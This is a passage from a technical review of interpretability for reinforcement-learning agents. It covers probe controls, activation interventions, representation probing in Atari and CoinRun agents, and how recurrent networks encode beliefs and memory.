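According to Belinkov, some researchers prefer simple probes, while others argue that only the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. A compromise is to report accuracy for a range of probe sizes. Hewitt and Liang also found that shrinking the hidden layer of their larger probe from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. But when they trained probes to predict which word each word depends on, the nonlinear ones remained more accurate even after such adjustments,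 so some of the structure apparently isn't available to a simpler probe.

### Correlated variables

Good controls don't guarantee that a probe has found the intended variable. In most games, the paddle follows the ball, so a probe for one can partly rely on the other. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on correlated features even when the intended variable's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

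In a small example with two activations, the sign of *h*₁ shows whether the ball is moving right, and the sign of *h*₂ shows whether the paddle is.

| Frame | *h*₁ (ball) | *h*₂ (paddle) | Ball moving right? | *h*₁ + *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | yes | 2 |
| B | 3 | −1 | yes | 2 |
| C | −1 | −1 | no | −2 |
| D | −3 | 1 | no | −2 |

A probe that uses only *h*₁ classifies every frame correctly, and its boundary is 1 away from the nearest frames. A probe that gives both activations equal weight is also always correct, but its boundary is 1.41 away. Standard training methods for classifiers tend to produce the second probe because they favor the larger distance. Over the four frames, the paddle's direction is useless for predicting the ball's, since it matches twice and differs twice. But matching in the hardest frames, A and C, is enough for the probe to include it.

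The best remedy is to test the probe on inputs where the variables are no longer correlated. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, did this with a robot controller that follows written instructions. Their probe predicted the fraction of time left in a task with an R² of 0.95. They then changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but kept the same camera images. The probe's output barely changed, although the robot had made no progress on the new task. They call success on the ordinary data weak decodability. Strong decodability requires the same probe to work on the altered inputs too. A probe at a different layer, trained with altered instructions, did respond to the change, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33.

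*Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes a statistical remedy, an encoding probe that predicts the activations from several properties at once instead of predicting a property from the activations. This shows how much each property explains beyond the others, but not whether the network uses any of them. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a property was the same in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could sometimes decode the property anyway.

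### Adding, erasing and swapping

To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the probe's weights:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

To move the probe's output from *ŷ* to a chosen value *y*′, α must be (*y*′ − *ŷ*)/‖*w*‖². If *w* is (3, 4), then ‖*w*‖² is 25, and moving the encoded ball by 50 pixels takes α = 2. The activations change by α*w* = (6, 8), and the probe's output rises by 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The arithmetic guarantees this rise, so the evidence has to come from the later layers. If the network uses this encoding of the ball's position, the paddle should move as if the ball were 50 pixels from where the screen shows it.

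Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this on their robot controller, using the direction from the probe with an R² of 0.95. Probes in later layers didn't detect the added progress, and the robot didn't start acting as it does later in the task. This failure is hard to interpret because the network may not use the variable, or may use it along a different direction. The direction that best predicts a variable isn't necessarily the one that later layers depend on.

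A second kind of intervention erases the direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

After this, *w* · *h*′ is 0 for every input, so the probe's output is always *b*. A new probe may still find the variable along another direction, so researchers often repeat the procedure until no linear probe succeeds. If the network then performs worse at its task, they conclude that it was using the variable. This test is called amnesic probing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts the main finding of the study that introduced it, which was that how well a probe can decode a property need not correlate with the property's importance for the task.

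But erasure can also damage other variables. In the four-frame example, erasing the probe's direction (1, 1) turns frames A and C into (0, 0), and frames B and D into (2, −2) and (−2, 2). B and D still encode the ball's direction, but A and C no longer encode the paddle's direction. A network that chose its moves only from *h*₂ would now play differently, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had been using the ball's direction. Kumar and colleagues found this damage in real text classifiers. Erasure removed more of the main task's features when the erased property was more strongly correlated with that task.

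The third method, activation patching, takes its new values from a real input. Suppose the ball is moving up in a source screen and down in a target screen. The intervention replaces one part of the target's activations with the same part of the source's:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

Here *P* is a matrix that selects the part to replace, such as a few units or a few directions. In a plain feedforward network, replacing the whole layer would reproduce the source's output. The experiment is informative when *P* selects only the supposed encoding of the ball's direction, and the network then responds as if the ball were rising and everything else were as in the target.

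In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared six methods for erasing or resetting what BERT, another language model, encodes about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. After each intervention, they used separate probes, trained on other data, to check whether it had fully changed this property and whether it had left another noun's number unchanged. No method did well on both counts in every layer. At all layers, setting a new value was more reliable than erasing the old one, so much of the criticism of interventions may apply specifically to erasure.

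### What makes an intervention convincing

A researcher who changes a layer's activations along a probe's direction should predict a specific effect in advance, such as "the paddle will move left", and check that unrelated behavior stays the same, because almost any large disturbance will change what a network does. They should also repeat the experiment with changes of the same size in random directions. If those move the paddle left nearly as often, the probe's direction has no special role in moving it.

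Where in the network the intervention takes place also matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish spatial from symbolic problems at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text. But the intervention's causal effect was concentrated around one early layer, and that layer didn't stand out in the probe scores.

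Finally, the edited activations should resemble those the network normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common methods violate this condition, including swapping activations between real inputs. Suppose a category's activations fill a disk of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk.

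In another of their examples, a network decides between categories A and B from four activations. It answers A if any of three hidden units is active. One of these units computes

$$u = \max(0,\; h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

and is silent for every natural input of either category. To turn a B into an A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the categories, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B vector (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which *u* = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network now answers A, just as the experimenter predicted, but only because of a unit that never contributes to an A in normal operation.

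An unnatural vector can be harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the edited activations differ from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts, because an edit that looks harmless in one context may change the output in another. They also reduced this difference in a language model by adding a penalty to the search for the right directions, without making the intervention less accurate.

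Liu and Chen (2026) set an unusually demanding test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They trained a recurrent network with a 192-dimensional hidden state to predict the motion of two colliding objects. They then edited the hidden state once to represent a different velocity for one object, and let the network predict 12 more steps without new observations. To pass, an edit had to make the whole predicted path match a simulation with the altered velocity, and had to do better than no edit, a random edit or an edit for the wrong target. Velocity edits that used four directions in the hidden state passed in at least two of three newly trained networks, the standard Liu and Chen had set beforehand. Edits to an object's position failed the controls for specificity.

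## How much of a game's state can be read from networks that see only pixels?

In 2015 the DeepMind team behind DQN published a two-dimensional map of the network's last hidden layer. They let DQN play *Space Invaders*, recorded the layer's 512 activations for each game state, and plotted each set of activations as a point, colored by the reward DQN expected. Neighboring points mostly came from similar screens, but some came from screens that looked different and had similar expected rewards.

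The team drew the map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbors close. For activation vectors *h* and their points *y* on the map, it computes the similarities

$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

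where σ adapts to how crowded the neighborhood is. It then moves the points until the similarities on the map match those in the layer as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch heavily penalizes separating two close neighbors, but hardly penalizes putting two unrelated vectors side by side. The map therefore preserves neighborhoods fairly well, while the distances between clusters mean little.

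Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, made such maps for three games, using 120,000 states, and colored them by variables such as the ball's direction. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel on one side so that the ball gets above the wall. DQN was still digging in three of the clusters, which differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the tunnel was open, play moved to other clusters, which differed in whether the ball was above or below the bricks.

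One cluster came from a bug that lets the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. DQN predicted as much reward in these states as in the ordinary tunnel states. Zahavy and colleagues took this as evidence that its representation reflects the game's dynamics and not only the pixels. But a ball above a wall with no opening looks unusual, so the pixels alone could explain why these states form a separate cluster.

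In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and surfaces for air, the clusters separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver. DQN made some use of whether it carried a diver, since it avoided surfacing fully without one. But having a diver on board did not raise its expected reward, and DQN sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies.

Maps like these are weak evidence of what a layer encodes. Researchers choose the colors and interpret the clusters by eye rather than measuring a score on new data. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a map of raw pixels would have clusters too. Neighboring points also have similar expected rewards, which is unsurprising because each of DQN's Q-values is a weighted sum of the same 512 activations plus a constant. Zahavy and colleagues did compare an automatic version of their clustering with 10,000 random groupings,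 none of which scored better on all their criteria. This rules out arbitrary clusters, but clusters based only on visual similarity might pass the same test.

Zahavy and colleagues also measured how sensitive DQN's value estimates were to each pixel, and found that they were sensitive to the score on the screen. In Breakout, the screen with the second wall of bricks looks just like the screen with the first except for the score, so sensitivity to the score might explain why agents of the time got stuck at around 450 of 896 possible points. However, such sensitivity maps depend heavily on the method. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several methods on agents trained to play a custom version of Pong. Gradient and perturbation methods assigned more than 60% of the relevance to the background, while layer-wise relevance propagation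 gave more weight to the objects. Zahavy and colleagues suggested a more direct test: training an agent that never sees the score.

### Labels from 128 bytes of memory

In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), Anand, Racah and colleagues labeled 308 variables in 22 games, using annotated copies of the games' code to work out what individual bytes of the console's 128-byte memory mean. One byte might hold a ball's horizontal position, the time left in a boxing match or the number of the current room.

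Anand and colleagues used the same convolutional design for all the networks in their main comparison. It turns one grayscale frame into 256 numbers. They froze each network and trained a separate linear probe for every variable on 35,000 frames, then tested the probes on 10,000 others, after removing duplicate frames and variables that hardly changed. Each variable is a byte, so each probe is a classifier with 256 possible answers, and an answer that is off by one counts as wrong, just like one that is off by a hundred.

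The table shows the average F1 scores on frames from random play. The variational autoencoder (VAE) learned to compress and rebuild each frame, and another network learned to predict the next frame. CPC and ST-DIM are contrastive methods, which train a network to tell matching frames from others. In the supervised case, the network and the probes trained together on the true labels, which estimates the best possible score.

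| Variables | Most common value | Untrained | VAE | Next frame | CPC | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Player's position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
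| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Average over games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The untrained network scored 0.44, about three times the score from always guessing the most common value. Without this control, the VAE's 0.40 would look like evidence of learning. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the VAE scored 0.01 and the untrained network 0.50.

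### Learning state by matching frames

ST-DIM, short for Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax, uses neither rewards nor labels. During training, the network has to find the frame that came next among a set of candidates. It compares the current frame *x*ₜ with one patch of each candidate *x*\*, and training minimizes

$$-\log\frac{\exp g_{m,n}(x_t,x_{t+1})}{\sum_{x^*}\exp g_{m,n}(x_t,x^*)}, \qquad g_{m,n}(x_t,x^*) = \phi(x_t)^{\top} W\,\phi_{m,n}(x^*)$$

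Here φ(*x*ₜ) is the 256-number representation of the current frame, and φₘₙ(*x*\*) contains the activations of an earlier convolutional layer at position (*m*, *n*), where the receptive field covers a sixteenth of the screen. *W* is a matrix of learned weights, and the sum runs over all candidates, including the true next frame. If four candidates score equally, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the true next frame scores 3 and the others 1, its share of the summed exponentials is 20.1/28.2, or 0.71, and the loss falls to 0.34.

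A second loss has the same form but compares a patch of the current frame with the patch at the same position in each candidate. The training objective sums both losses over all positions. Since the scores are weighted sums of the activations, the method favors information that a linear probe can read. That helps ST-DIM on this benchmark, so its lead may partly reflect how well its training objective fits the test.

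ST-DIM's use of patches helps it represent small objects. A ball of eight pixels covers about 0.02% of a 160×210 screen, so leaving it out adds almost no error for a network that reconstructs frames. The VAE scored 0.18 on small objects, slightly below the untrained network, while ST-DIM scored 0.51. In ST-DIM, the patch with the ball has its own loss, and the ball may be the only thing in that patch that distinguishes one frame from another. A version of ST-DIM that compared only whole-frame representations scored 0.37.

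Boxing shows another advantage of matching patches. The screen includes a countdown clock, and a network that encodes the clock can match frames almost perfectly without encoding the boxers. CPC scored 0.79 on the clock but only between 0.04 and 0.19 on the boxers' coordinates. ST-DIM scored 0.92 on the clock and between 0.37 and 0.56 on the coordinates, because the clock doesn't help to match patches that don't contain it. The network that predicted the next frame scored 0.27 on the clock and between 0.42 and 0.54 on the coordinates, because the boxers occupy many more pixels than the clock and so count for more in its training objective.

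The choice of wrong candidates matters too, because a network can tell two Atari games apart without any information about where anything is. When Anand and colleagues took the wrong candidates from a different game, the average score fell from 0.68 to 0.26, well below the untrained network's score.

*Learning Task-Independent Game State Representations from Unlabeled Images* (Trivedi, Makantasis and colleagues, 2022) extended this kind of test to three 3D games: a shooter, a driving simulator and a football game. Its methods didn't use the order of the frames. A ResNet-50 was trained to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same frame. Linear probes predicted the game's variables better from these representations than from those of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. The comparison shows that training on game images helps, but not how much of the result comes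 from the architecture alone.

### Agents that play well and score badly

None of the networks in the table had learned to play. In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used method that raises, in small steps, the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. Each agent trained on 50 million frames of its game. Averaged over the 22 games, five of which are in the table, the agents' features scored 0.27, compared with 0.38 for the untrained network on the same frames.

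| Game | Agent's average score | Most common value | Untrained | PPO agent | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 580 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Boxing | 93 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Tennis | −4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Average over 22 games | – | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

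The agents' features scored below the untrained network's in 20 games, tied in Asteroids and did better only in Tennis. The Pong agent won by the maximum margin of 21 points, but linear probes recovered hardly any of the labeled variables from its features.

Part of the average gap comes from agents that never learned their game. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye and Venture, the agents' average score was zero or below, so they had little or no reward to learn from. Without these four games, the averages are 0.29 and 0.35, and the gap is about half its original size. But that doesn't explain the gaps in Pong, Breakout or Boxing.

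One explanation is that earning reward requires only a small part of the state. In Breakout, 31 of the 35 labeled variables are in the miscellaneous group, which includes whether each brick is still there, and an agent can return the ball without tracking every brick. The network may also encode the variables that matter in a different form. The paddle has to move 20 pixels in the same direction whether the ball is at 120 and the paddle at 100, or the ball is at 80 and the paddle at 60. A network that encodes only the difference between the two positions can play well, but a probe can't recover either position from that difference.

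The agents may also encode a variable in a way that a linear probe can't read, or too coarsely for a probe that has to predict the exact value. A regression score would still reflect how close the predictions come. Comparing R² with F1, and linear probes with slightly larger ones, could help distinguish these possibilities from a true lack of information.

The result may also depend on the layer. In these agents, a single linear step leads from the end of the shared network to the action probabilities and the value estimate, so training can discard any information there that those outputs don't need. An earlier layer may keep more. Random filters haven't been trained to discard the score or the bricks. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), PPO agents learn Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders on top of convolutional layers with random weights that never change,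 so they have to get what they need from features like those of the untrained control.

Anand and colleagues call their result preliminary and ask for tests on other agents and models. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) provides some support from a simulated running robot. A linear projection recovered the robot's body state easily when the image network had also trained to rebuild its input, but with much more difficulty when it had trained on reward alone. The VAE, which also rebuilds images, did badly on Atari, perhaps because a ball takes up much less of the image than the robot's body does.

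### Object detectors in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for features in a middle layer instead and got a more positive result. Their agent played CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past saws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates a new layout for every level. The agent's network received one 64×64 color image at a time and had no memory, so the game displayed the character's velocity as two shaded squares in a corner. After about 2 billion steps of PPO training, the agent failed about one level in 200.

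The researchers concentrated on the third of five convolutional layers. They grouped the layer's 32 feature maps into a small number of directions using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers as sums of a few recurring patterns. Then they looked at the image patches that activated each direction most. The directions responded to coins, saws, enemies moving left and the edges of platforms, among other things. Some responded to unrelated things in different places. The coin detector, for example, also responded to the corner square that indicates the character is running right at full speed.

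To see which detectors affected the agent's estimate of success, they used integrated gradients. For activations *a* and a value estimate *F*(*a*), the attribution is

$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha\right)\odot a$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Suppose the value rises with one activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays at 1. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so the gradient alone would give the feature no credit. Between 0 and 2 the average gradient is ½, which gives an attribution of ½ × 2 = 1, the feature's full contribution. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the value estimate for the image and the estimate when all the layer's activations are zero.

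Coins usually received positive attributions, while saws and enemies received negative ones. The method also explained some errors. The estimated chance of success once rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and once fell from 94% to 85% because it mistook the crouching character for a saw.

The signs can be misleading when features occur together. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If the estimate should rise by 2% there, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. (The same correlation lets some CoinRun agents learn to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.)

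As a quantitative check, Hilton and colleagues changed the weights of the next layer so that one direction in the activations no longer affected it, which is equivalent to erasing that direction. They tested each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character hit when it failed.

| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
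| Saw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit caused many more failures of the predicted kind and left most others unchanged. Enemies can turn around, which may explain the rise from 0.12% to 0.97%. This targeted change in behavior is much stronger evidence than a t-SNE map or a probe score. But the edit didn't make the agent completely blind to saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible on the screen, the original network hit them in 32.20% of levels, more often than the edited network hit visible ones, so the edited network must have other ways of detecting them.

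Unlike Anand and colleagues, Hilton and colleagues did not measure how accurately a probe could recover each object's position. The two results are compatible, because a network can have a saw detector that affects its jumps and still encode most of the game's variables poorly. The choice of layer mattered in CoinRun too, since interpretable features were much harder to find in the other layers. Feature visualization failed beyond the first layer, producing only clouds of color. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network recognizes objects by small configurations of pixels, a method that works in the game but gives unpredictable results on other images.

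### Does variety make features interpretable?

CoinRun randomizes where objects are, and Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features for objects. The game doesn't randomize the objects' basic appearance or its own rules, and the layers below and above seemed to contain memorized color patterns and mixtures of objects that were hard to interpret. The researchers therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis: a network needs varied training data at a given level, such as the level of objects, to develop interpretable features there, and enough variety will usually produce them. They expected exceptions to the second part because a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

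To test it, they trained two agents on each of several fixed sets of levels. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features was interpretable, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. The table shows averages over the two agents and, for the share of interpretable features, over both researchers as well.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
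|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed over 99% of their training levels, so even those trained on few levels had learned to play, but they relied more on memory. One agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how many steps remained by using irrelevant background objects.

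The trend is clear from 1,000 training levels upward, but below that the agents got better at new levels without gaining interpretable features. The judgments were also noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of training levels from an agent's value estimates, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

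If the hypothesis is correct, it could help explain the PPO result on Atari. Those games vary much less than CoinRun's generated levels, so an agent may be able to rely on shortcuts instead of general detectors. But comparing the two studies can't establish this, because the games, layers and measurements all differ. A proper test would apply the same probes to agents trained on a few levels of one game and agents trained on many.

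### When reward does teach state

Anand and colleagues' benchmark did not show whether agents with better probe scores play better. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this criticism of earlier probes for object positions and game scores. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) reports a connection for agents that solve sliding-tile puzzles from images. After training the agents with PPO or SAC, the researchers froze the agents' image networks and used probes to predict the arrangement of the tiles. Agents with higher probe accuracy needed fewer steps to reach 80% success, with a correlation of −0.81.

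In a sliding puzzle, the arrangement of the tiles is exactly what an agent needs to choose its moves, so this result fits the idea that agents learn from reward to represent the parts of the state that matter for the task. The correlation doesn't show that better features caused faster learning, because the agents trained on image collections of different sizes, and larger collections may make both the probing and the puzzles harder.

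How much can be decoded also depends heavily on the training objective. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), a decoder could recover a recurrent agent's position better than chance only if the agent had also been trained to track its own movement. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, found that object positions and scores could be linearly decoded from networks that had learned to simulate Breakout and Pong.

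*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) removes the visual problem by using symbols instead of pixels. In one family of tasks, a binary number builds up digit by digit. The agent chooses about half the digits, chance determines the rest, and the agent earns a reward only if the final number is divisible by *k*. To choose well, it must track the remainder, which it never observes directly. A recurrent network trained on the correct remainders learned to track them perfectly for every *k* tested, so the architecture was sufficient.

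When *k* was 2 or 3, the probe improved on guessing the most common state by about as much for agents trained with PPO on reward alone as for agents also trained to predict the remainder. When *k* was 11, the improvement for the reward-only agents was only about a third as large. Across Allchin's tasks, most agents that failed to encode the state earned little reward, and few agents earned high rewards without a decodable state. The Pong agent, with its perfect score and F1 of 0.09, may therefore be unusual, or it may encode the game in a form that Anand and colleagues' probes could not read.

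## How do recurrent networks keep track of what is not on the screen?

In the T-Maze, a standard test of memory, an agent sees a signal once, at the start of a long corridor. The signal shows whether a treasure is up or down at the far end. If the corridor is 50 steps long, stacking the last four frames, as DQN does, doesn't help, because the agent has to remember one bit of information from the first step to the last.

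A complete record of past observations and actions would contain the missing information, but the record grows with every step and most of it is irrelevant. A better memory would keep only what matters for the future.

### The belief state

The belief state is the probability distribution over latent states given everything the agent has observed and done so far. If *b*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, and the agent takes action *a* and then observes *o*′, the new belief is

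$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o'\mid s')\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o'\mid s'')\sum_s T(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

*T* is the probability of moving from one state to another, and *O* is the probability of an observation in a given state. The sum over *s* gives a prediction of the current state, *O* reweights that prediction by how probable the observation is in each state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

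For example, suppose an object is behind the left or the right door, with equal probability, and a sensor that is right 80% of the time reads "left". The probability of "left" becomes

$$\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.5} = 0.80$$

If a second, independent reading is also "left", the probability rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If the second reading is "right" instead, the two cancel and the probability returns to 0.5. The order of the readings doesn't matter, so an agent only needs to remember how many more times it has read "left" than "right".

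Now suppose the object has a 10% chance of switching doors between readings. After the first reading, the prediction step lowers the probability of the left door from 0.80 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a second "left" reading raises it to only 0.92. Older readings count for less because the object may have moved since.

The best action and its expected reward depend on the history only through the belief state, so an agent that keeps the belief state can forget the history itself. But calculating it requires the exact probabilities *T* and *O*, which a learning agent doesn't have, and most games have far too many states to list. So agents can learn only an approximation of it, and may not learn even that.

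### How an LSTM keeps a value

A simple recurrent layer recomputes its whole hidden state at every step, so a stored value easily gets overwritten. The LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector *c*, the cell state. In the version now in common use, the updates are

$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

where ⊙ again multiplies matching entries. The vector *g* holds candidate values between −1 and 1. The forget gate *f*, the input gate *i* and the output gate *o* hold numbers between 0 and 1, and the layer computes all of them from the new input and its previous output *h*. With *f* near 1 and *i* near 0, a cell keeps its value. With *f* near 0 and *i* near 1, it replaces the value.

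An LSTM cell could solve the two-door problem. Each "left" reading opens the input gate and adds about 1, each "right" reading subtracts about 1, and the forget gate stays near 1. The cell then holds *c*, the number of "left" readings minus the number of "right" readings. The probability of "left" is 1/(1 + 4^(−*c*)), which is 0.80 for *c* = 1 and 0.94 for *c* = 2. If the object can switch doors, a forget gate of about 0.75 makes the correct adjustment after the first reading.

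An LSTM's forget gate must stay very close to 1 to preserve a value for many steps. A gate of 0.99 preserves 61% of a value over 50 steps, but a gate of 0.9 preserves only 0.5%. During training, the gradient for storing the value at the start travels back along the same path and shrinks by the same factor. An LSTM can therefore have trouble learning the solution to the T-Maze even though it can represent it.

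### Do hidden states come to carry beliefs?

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested this in small tasks where they could calculate or closely approximate the correct belief. They trained five kinds of recurrent network with Hausknecht and Stone's method, which trains networks to estimate Q-values accurately without training them to represent beliefs. During training, they repeatedly estimated the mutual information between each network's hidden state and the belief.

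In the T-Maze with a 50-step corridor, position and layout can combine in 102 ways, so the belief can carry at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best agents' hidden states reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The LSTM did worst on both measures. The most successful networks included two with bistable cells, which are designed to settle at one of two stable values, so what they store doesn't fade.

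Lambrechts and colleagues also made a version of the maze in which the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. In another task, Mountain Hike, the agent climbs toward a summit and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. In the harder variant, the direction it is facing is also unknown. The table shows how closely reward followed mutual information across networks and stages of training.

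| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze with random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The ordinary T-Maze is a weak test of beliefs, because an agent with a good memory can always determine exactly where it is and where the treasure is. The belief then puts all its probability on one state, so encoding the belief is the same as encoding the state. Position also accounts for 5.67 of the 6.67 bits, while the layout, which decides which way to turn, accounts for only one. In the other tasks, which involve real uncertainty, the information about the belief also rose during training.

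When Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, the hidden states gained information about the relevant part of the belief during training and lost information about the irrelevant part. In the T-Maze, both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. This fits the low probe scores of the Atari agents trained on reward.

Mutual information measures any statistical dependence, however complicated, so these results don't show that a linear probe could decode the beliefs. The results are also correlational, because nobody edited a hidden state to represent a different belief and checked whether the agent acted on it.

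### Two hundred questions about capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) looked for memory in agents playing a much richer game, capture the flag in a modified version of the shooter *Quake III Arena*. Two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and every game uses a new, randomly generated map. Each agent sees only its own first-person view, so its teammate, its opponents and both flags are often out of sight.

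The agent's convolutional layers feed an LSTM that updates at every step, and a second LSTM updates only once every several steps. Both can write to and read from an external memory, which is a table of stored vectors. After about 450,000 training games, a pair of these agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than a pair of human players.

The team wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 variables. For each variable, they trained a linear probe on the hidden states of the two LSTMs, using 4.5 million game situations, and tested it on separate games. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, which is 50% for guessing.

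Probes for whether both flags were lying away from their bases reached an AUC of 91%, compared with 70% for a simpler agent that had one LSTM and was trained by playing against itself. During training, information about the agent's own base became decodable first, followed by information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later by information about tagging opponents and the teammate's situation.

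Jaderberg and colleagues found that single units came to represent some facts. For example, one unit was active when the agent's teammate was carrying the flag. After 45,000 games this information was spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games one unit was enough to decode it. They counted a unit as selective if a simple threshold on its activation classified more than 97% of the steps correctly. They found four such units, compared with two in the simpler agent.

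How much of this requires memory is less clear. The game displays the status of the flags on the screen, so an agent can know that a flag is missing from its base without having seen anyone take it. A sensitivity map for one unit, which encoded whether an opponent held a flag, shows it responding to that display at one point. The questions about the past also reach back only 20 frames, which is at most about 1.3 seconds at the agent's 15 frames per second. Questions about the future test something else again, since an agent's own plans help to determine where it will be. (A recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, also carries information about its coming moves.)

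The external memory provides better evidence of longer storage. The team recorded where the agent was when it wrote the entries it later read most often. Early in a game on a new map, it mostly read entries written along its recent path. Once it had found both bases, it mostly read entries written near their entrances, far more often than it would have by chance. This pattern held across 1,000 maps and emerged during training. It shows which memories the agent retrieves, but not what it does with them.

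### Maps in agents that cannot see

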